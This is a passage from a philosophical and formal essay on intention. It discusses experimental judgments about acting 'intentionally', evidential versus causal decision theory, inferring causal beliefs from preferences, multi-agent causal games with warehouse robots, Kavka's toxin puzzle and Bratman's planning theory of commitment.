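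Quillien and German considered whether participants thought that Mr B cared less when one vote was enough. They ruled this out because, in both versions, participants thought his vote revealed more about what he cared about than Mr A's did. But a man can care a great deal about a result and know that his vote will hardly affect it. An experiment in which neither man knew how the other usually votes would help to separate the two explanations.

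### Luck

Experiments have also examined people who succeed by luck. Quillien and German describe an earlier study by Knobe in which 79 per cent of participants said that an expert marksman hit the bull's-eye intentionally, but only 28 per cent said so of a novice whose hand slipped and whose wild shot landed there anyway. Quillien argues in *Luck and intentional action* that the novice's desire was too unreliable a cause of the hit, because he could easily have had the same desire and missed. In new experiments, people who denied that a lucky result was intentional also tended to deny that it happened because the agent wanted it.

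Quillien applies the same idea to a puzzle about means. Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it opens. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally, although opening it was the only way to kill him. Quillien's explanation is that Bill would have lived if Joan had not wanted to kill him, whereas box eight might well have opened even if she had wanted to open box three. Other researchers argue that people deny that an action was intentional when the agent does not know how to perform it. Quillien found that causal judgments matched judgments about "intentionally" more closely than the rival factors did.

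It sounds natural to say that Joan pulled the lever *in order to* open box eight and release the poison, though her case seems to conflict with the principle that anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. The formal definitions also imply that she pulled it for this purpose, since she would have no reason to pull the lever if box eight were going to open in the same cases anyway.

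### What the experiments support

Whether people say that someone brought about an outcome intentionally does not depend only on whether he acted in order to bring it about. Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, although he did not start the programme in order to harm it. Most also deny that the novice hit the bull's-eye intentionally, even though he fired in order to hit it. Quillien and German's account fits the data on "intentionally" best, though the committee study leaves open whether the agents' own beliefs also matter. Other words may also combine intention and causation. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg find that people consider both what someone intended and what difference her action made when they judge whether she helped or hindered another person.

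The Knobe effect is therefore a weak objection to the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues, which concern what an action was for. The evidence for these definitions is also limited, and the results about Hank do not favour either one over the other. Choosing between them would require cases on which they disagree, such as the recommendation algorithm whose user falls asleep. Asking people whether the student studied in order to get a job would test both definitions but could not distinguish them, because they imply the same answer.

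Judgments about words have further limits. Someone asked only whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" may say yes because "no" would seem to excuse him, though they might have preferred to say he did it knowingly. A court may also have good reasons to use a stricter or looser notion of intent than most people do.

Surveys cannot easily settle the choice of variables either. A researcher could ask whether the bystander pulled the lever in order to hit the man, which already separates the hit from the death, or ask only whether she meant to kill him, which does not. Even if people answered yes to both questions, we would not know whether they thought of the hit and the death as one event or two.

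## Causal belief in decision and game theory, and commitment over time

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and the utility-based one by Ward and colleagues both compare expected utilities. To calculate an expected utility we need a probability for each result of each act, and decision theorists disagree about whether that probability must depend on the agent's causal beliefs.

### Two kinds of expected utility

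*Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of an outcome o given that the agent does the act a, written P(o | a). *Causal decision theory* uses the probability that o would have if she did a. In a causal model, this is the probability after an intervention, written P(o | do(a)). If u(o) is the utility of an outcome, including the effort of acting, then:

evidential expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

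causal expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The two can differ when an act is evidence of something it does not influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this kind of evidence with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, but the first does not influence the second.

Causal decision theorists first stated their view in terms of counterfactuals. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, weight each outcome by the probability of the sentence "if I did a, o would happen". David Lewis (1981), in *Causal decision theory*, uses *dependency hypotheses*, which are full accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does. The agent calculates an act's value under each hypothesis and weights it by the hypothesis's probability.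 Lewis objects that the noncausal theory recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good news about things one cannot control.

Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that Gibbard and Harper's causal formula agrees with Lewis's as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Suppose instead that a bet on a fair coin costs $100 and pays $1 if you win, and that nothing settles how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "If I took the bet, I would lose $100" both have probability zero. Gibbard and Harper's formula therefore gives the bet a value of zero, which makes it permissible to take. Lewis's formula uses the chances the coin would have and gives the bet a value of −$99.50.

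Structural causal models avoid this problem because the context and the act together fix every variable. Interventions also exclude a misleading reading of counterfactuals, in which a different act would have had different causes. For example, an intervention that gets someone out of bed early does not change her genes, even though "If she had got up early, she would have had different genes" can sound true.

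### The early riser

Suppose half of all people have a gene that makes them likely to get up early and to live past ninety. Getting up early has no effect on how long anyone lives.

| | Gets up early | Lives past ninety |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the gene** | 80% | 90% |
| **Lacks the gene** | 20% | 40% |

The case resembles a standard example that *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) calls Fisher's smoking gene problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer.

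Of the people who get up early, 80 per cent have the gene, so 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 per cent of them live past ninety. Of those who stay in bed, only 50 per cent live past ninety. If we made everyone get up early, or everyone stay in bed, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 per cent either way.

Vera knows all this but has not had her genes tested. A long life is worth 100 to her, and getting up early subtracts 10.

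| | Evidential expected utility | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Get up early** | 80 − 10 = 70 | 65 − 10 = 55 |
| **Stay in bed** | 50 | 65 |

Vera follows evidential decision theory, so she gets up.

A defender of evidential decision theory might reply that Vera would have better evidence than this. Suppose the gene influences whether people get up only by making them feel wide awake at dawn. When Vera wakes, she can tell how awake she feels, and among people who feel equally awake, those who get up live no longer than those who don't. Getting up then gives her no further evidence about how long she will live, so both theories tell her to stay in bed. The theories disagree only if the gene influences her choice in some way she can't notice.

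### What the early riser intends

Leo has also read that early risers live longer, but he thinks getting up early is the reason. In his causal model, getting up gives him an 80 per cent chance of a long life and staying in bed gives him a 50 per cent chance. He has the same utilities as Vera, so getting up is worth 70 to him and staying in bed is worth 50. He sets his alarm for the same time as Vera.

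Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that Leo intends to live long. If he were guaranteed the life he would have had by getting up, staying in bed would be worth 80, and he would have no reason to get up. This holds even though his belief is false, because intention depends on what he believes.

Vera does not intend to live long. If we guaranteed her the lifespan she would have had by getting up, she would gain nothing, because she knows she would live that long anyway. This verdict seems right, because if a friend pointed out that she would live just as long if she stayed in bed, she would agree and get up all the same. Leo, told the same thing about himself, would have to dispute it or change his plans.

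Both hope for a long life, and for both, getting up comes before it and makes it more probable. An account of intention that requires only that an act make the desired result "more likely" would therefore have to specify which probability it uses. Sinhababu's account has such a condition, which excludes Vera only if we read it causally.

However, the 2018 definition also implies, strangely, that Vera did not intend to get up. It counts an act as intended only if no alternative has a higher causal expected utility, and staying in bed is worth 65 while getting up is worth 55. But she thought about it, set an alarm and got up on purpose. Causal decision theorists would say that she chose badly, but she still chose to get up. Lewis acknowledges that many philosophers who understand these problems well disagree with him about what is rational, and a definition of intention should not imply that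 people who act on the opposing view do so unintentionally.

We can avoid this by separating Vera's decision rule from the test of what her choice is for. She chooses by evidential expected utility, and we then ask whether guaranteeing any *effect* of getting up would change her mind. No such guarantee would, so she does not get up in order to bring anything about. She still gets up for a reason, though a genetic test would change her mind, because she would rather stay in bed whether she knew she had the gene or knew she lacked it.

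### Recovering causal beliefs from preferences

We need some way to tell Vera and Leo apart without asking them what they believe. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows how to infer a person's causal model from her preferences among interventions. These interventions may be conditional, such as "if the interest rate is 5 per cent, borrow a million dollars".

Their main idea is that if someone thinks setting Y to y already makes Z equal z, she will not care whether we also set Z to z directly. Ana is indifferent between "burn the garage" and "burn the garage and have the insurance money arrive", because she thinks the fire will bring the money. But she is not indifferent between "leave the garage alone" and "leave the garage alone and have the money arrive". We can infer from these two preferences that she thinks the money depends on the fire.

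Halpern and Piermont prove that a person's preferences fit some causal model, with probabilities over contexts and a utility function, if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- **Cancellation.** If two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions, equally often, in every possible situation, she cannot prefer the first list to the second item by item.
- **Model uniqueness.** She is unsure about the context but not about the equations.
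- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every other variable has some value.
- **Centeredness.** Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
- **Recursivity.** Her causal beliefs contain no loops.

Leo's preferences can satisfy these axioms, but Vera's probably do not. She prefers staying in bed if she has the gene and also if she lacks it, but prefers getting up when she does not know. If her preferences among conditional actions follow the same pattern, they violate cancellation, and no causal model fits them. A researcher who observed only that both get up at five might attribute Leo's causal belief to Vera.

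The method cannot recover beliefs about things the person does not care about. Louis, who bombs a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus, does not care whether the other guest, Sibella, dies. He is indifferent between "plant the bomb and Sibella dies" and "plant the bomb and Sibella lives", so his preferences do not show which he expects. Halpern and Piermont prove that the model is unique exactly when a stronger form of definiteness holds, under which only one value of each variable passes the indifference test. This gap does not affect direct intention here, because Sibella's death cannot belong to a minimal set if Louis never cares about it. It does matter for oblique intent, since a court needs to know whether he foresaw her death.

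Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, also derives causal beliefs from preferences, but obtains a graph of causes and effects instead of equations. The graph has to match the person's beliefs about which variables are statistically independent. A graph can show that Leo thinks early rising affects length of life, but we need the equations to calculate what he would do if a long life were guaranteed.

### The ritual and the cobras

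In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model agents who choose by their causal beliefs, observe what happens and revise those beliefs. Each agent also has fallback beliefs, which she adopts if she sees something her current beliefs rule out. She has reached a *steady state* when the action she believes is best produces only observations that leave her beliefs unchanged. Those beliefs can still be false, so Leo may never discover his mistake.

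In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe that otherwise the sun will not rise. In their model, performing the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0, which is consistent with the sunrise being worth 10 and the ritual subtracting 1. Every morning they perform the ritual and the sun rises, as they predicted. If they skipped the ritual once, they would learn that the sun rises without it, but they never have a reason to skip it.

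The tribe intends the sunrise, but the woman who eats breakfast before dawn does not. If the sunrise were guaranteed, skipping the ritual would be worth 10, so the tribe would stay in bed. The woman and the tribe see the same order of events each morning and differ only in what they think the sunrise depends on.

In the other example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes until none are left. Instead they breed cobras to collect the bounty, and many escape.

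| | Cobras (0–2) | Governor's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **No bounty** | 1 | −2 |
| **Bounty, as he expects** | 0 | −1 |
| **Bounty, as it turns out** | 2 | −5 |

The governor offers the bounty to reduce the number of cobras, because having no cobras without a bounty would be worth 0 to him. But the bounty increases their number. Since his beliefs ruled this out, he adopts his fallback beliefs, which are correct, and withdraws the bounty.

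Such agents always reach a steady state if the context never varies and the true model is among those they could come to consider. If the context varies, they may not. Suppose a woman can press a left or a right button for a prize. She is sure that one button works 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, each works half of the time. If she keeps pressing the right button, she sees it work half of the time and becomes convinced that the left one is better. She then switches, and the same thing happens with the left button. She intends to win the prize at every press, but Halpern and colleagues prove that she goes on switching forever.

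### Robots on patrol

So far, only one agent has been making choices. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) extend causal models to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, and adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention to these *causal games*.

Their example has two robots in a warehouse. The first fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. The second sees how the first is moving and decides whether to patrol. If it patrols, it repairs anything broken, but with probability 1/2 it gets in the first robot's way and stops it from completing its order. The second robot receives 6 if everything ends up in good repair, and loses 1 if it patrols.

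If the first robot moves quickly, patrolling is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to the second robot and not patrolling is worth 6 × 2/3 = 4, so it patrols. Hammond and colleagues conclude that the second robot does not intend to obstruct the first. Guaranteeing the obstruction would not raise the value of not patrolling, so no minimal set contains the obstruction.

They identify the minimal set as the second robot's own utility. This is correct but not very informative, because if we guarantee an agent the utility it would get from an action, any alternative becomes just as good. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's original version avoids this answer because their model has no variable for utility. A better description of the robot's behaviour would need a variable for whether the warehouse ends up in good repair. If that were guaranteed, not patrolling would be worth 6, so the robot patrols to keep the warehouse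 in good repair.

Causal games represent the actual situation and assume that all the agents know it. Hammond and colleagues say that this may suit a judge or a system designer, and that relaxing the assumption should allow definitions that depend on each agent's own beliefs. Unless it is relaxed, the definition cannot handle Leo or the governor, whose intentions rest on mistaken beliefs.

In a game, an agent can also aim to influence another agent's choice in advance. Suppose the second robot, when it patrols, gets in the way slightly more often, with probability 0.6, and the first robot receives nothing when that happens. An unobstructed order is worth 2 to the first robot if it moves slowly and 4 if it moves quickly (5 minus an average of 1 for breakages). If it expects a patrol whenever it moves quickly, moving quickly is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so it moves slowly. The second robot then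 never has to patrol and receives 6. If the second robot's policy were never to patrol, the first would move quickly and the second would receive only 4.

The second robot's policy of patrolling whenever the first one speeds therefore serves to slow the first one down. The definition misses this purpose because it varies a single decision and keeps everyone's policies fixed. The framework could represent the purpose, since it includes variables for the agents' policies and shows how they depend on each other. But to count the deterrent effect as intended, we would have to apply the definition to the adoption of a policy rather than to a particular patrol. We would also need to explain why the second robot sticks to its policy if the first one does speed.

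### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about intending to do something you will later have no reason to do. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you have the intention of drinking it the next afternoon, he will give you a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink it to get the money.

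Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and drinking subtracts 10. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 90, while doing neither is worth 0. But by tomorrow afternoon, drinking can only make you ill. You know tonight that you will see this tomorrow, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

Kavka concluded that a rational person could not form the intention to drink the toxin. David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an action is rational if it makes one's life go as well as possible within the commitments one has already made. Someone who committed herself the night before should therefore drink it.

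The puzzle shows that an intention for the future can have effects that the intended action does not have. The billionaire pays you for intending at midnight to drink the toxin, not for drinking it the next day. The causal definitions explain why you might *try to form* the intention, because you would not try if you were going to be paid anyway. They also imply that nobody who knows the money has already arrived could drink the toxin in order to get it. But they do not specify what it would be to have the intention at midnight.

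### Plans and reconsideration

Bratman's planning theory describes intending a future action as being settled on it, in a way that guides later thinking and action. Plans are usually *partial*, so a person can settle on flying home on Sunday and decide later how to get to the airport.

Plans also have to be stable, because a person who reopened every question whenever she had a spare moment would gain little by planning. Suppose she has chosen the cab, which is worth 10. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bus would turn out to be worth 12 if she reconsidered, but reconsidering would subtract 1. Her expected gain is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the 1 she would lose, so she does better not to reconsider. But making this calculation every time would itself be a kind of reconsidering. Bratman therefore assesses people's general habits of reconsidering or not by how well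 those habits serve them over time.

On Bratman's view, intentions should be stable only within limits, and an intention to drink the toxin falls outside them. By the afternoon, you would have an obvious reason to reconsider and nothing to gain by drinking it, so Bratman sides with Kavka against Gauthier.

Stability is also different from consistent preferences. Halpern and Piermont expect someone who reasons with a causal model to have the same preferences about a series of simple interventions whether she considers them together or one at a time. This consistency prevents some changes of mind, but not all. If the cab and the bus are equally good, a traveler can switch between them all afternoon and still have consistent preferences. Once he has settled on the cab, however, he has a reason to stop thinking about the bus.

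### Theories that put commitment first

Since 1990, some researchers have started with commitment and left aside what an action is for. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating intentions as entries in a database. One list contains the agent's beliefs, another contains the actions she plans to take at particular times, and the two must be consistent. If she intends to take a cab at six, she believes that the cab ride will have its usual results. She must not believe that there will be no cabs, but she need not be certain that there will be one.

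Marc van Zee and colleagues developed this idea into a logic in 2020. In their theory, the preconditions of intended actions serve as assumptions. An agent stays committed to her plans as long as carrying them all out is consistent with her beliefs. If she hears of a cab strike or takes on a plan that conflicts with an earlier one, she has to revise her lists. The theory gives rules for revising them repeatedly.

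This fits planning better than Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, which an agent may drop only when she thinks them achieved or impossible. However, it does not determine what a plan is for. The woman who eats before dawn and the member of the tribe who thinks that breakfast makes the sun rise both have "eat breakfast at six" among their plans and "the sun will be up at seven" among their beliefs. The tribesman's beliefs about the results of actions include the sunrise, but they also include every side effect he foresees. Similarly, Ana's list of plans would contain the fire, and her beliefs would contain both the money and the smoke, but neither would show that she wants the money and not the smoke.

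### Does choosing a policy commit the agent?

Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets Ashton's requirement of commitment to future actions, because an agent who chooses a policy commits to her future decisions.

Their formal model has only one decision, and they leave models with several decisions to later work. That decision can be the choice of a rule that governs a long series of actions, which is a reasonable way to describe a program whose rule someone fixes before it runs. But an agent in such a model has no later moment at which she could keep or abandon her policy, so her commitment is simply an assumption of the model.

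The toxin puzzle shows how much this assumes. If you choose a complete policy at midnight and cannot depart from it, "drink tomorrow" is worth 90 and "don't drink" is worth 0, so you would choose to drink. If the money were guaranteed, not drinking would be worth 100, so the definition implies that you intend to get the money. This resembles Gauthier's answer, but we reached it by removing your chance to change your mind. If we add a second decision in the afternoon, not drinking is better by 10, and we have Kavka's problem again.

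Policies also specify more than plans do. If Ana decides on Monday to burn down her garage on Friday, her policy must already specify what she will do if it rains, if her insurance is cancelled or if her sister visits. Bratman's planners leave such things open because they do not have time to consider them all.

### Combining dependence with commitment

Herzig and Lorini come closest to combining the two, with both a dependence clause and an account of why goals persist. If an agent comes to believe that others will guarantee the outcome, she stops intending it, though she keeps it as a goal. But their definition includes no action or plan of hers, so it cannot specify what she is committed to doing. The definitions based on causal models do identify what an action is for, but they consider only one choice at a time.

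A combined definition might say that an agent intends an outcome by a plan if:

- she has settled on the plan, and does not reopen the question without some prompt;
- the outcome belongs to a minimal set that, if guaranteed, would remove her reason to keep the plan;
- learning that the outcomes in this set no longer depend on the plan would prompt her to reconsider it.

The last condition uses causal dependence to determine when a commitment should lapse. Ana would reconsider if the insurer paid her by mistake before Friday or cancelled her policy, since in both cases the payout would no longer depend on the fire. She would not have to reconsider just because the wind changed and the smoke would miss her neighbour's washing. In the toxin puzzle, the condition supports Kavka. You know at midnight that by morning the money will no longer depend on your drinking, so the plan would lapse before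 you carried it out. Gauthier would therefore reject the condition.

Commitment may also help with a problem that the dependence test creates when used alone. Dudley and Dick have each promised to rescue Little Nell from the railway tracks if the other does not. If both reason only about what the other would do, their reasoning can go back and forth without end. But if Dudley commits to going and tells Dick, Dick can go home.

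A strict reading of the last condition would spoil this solution. Dudley knows Dick would have gone in his place, so he might think Nell's safety never depended on his plan and start to reconsider. He should instead consider what depends on him now. Once Dick has gone home because he trusts Dudley, and can't get back to the tracks in time, Nell will live only if Dudley keeps to his plan.
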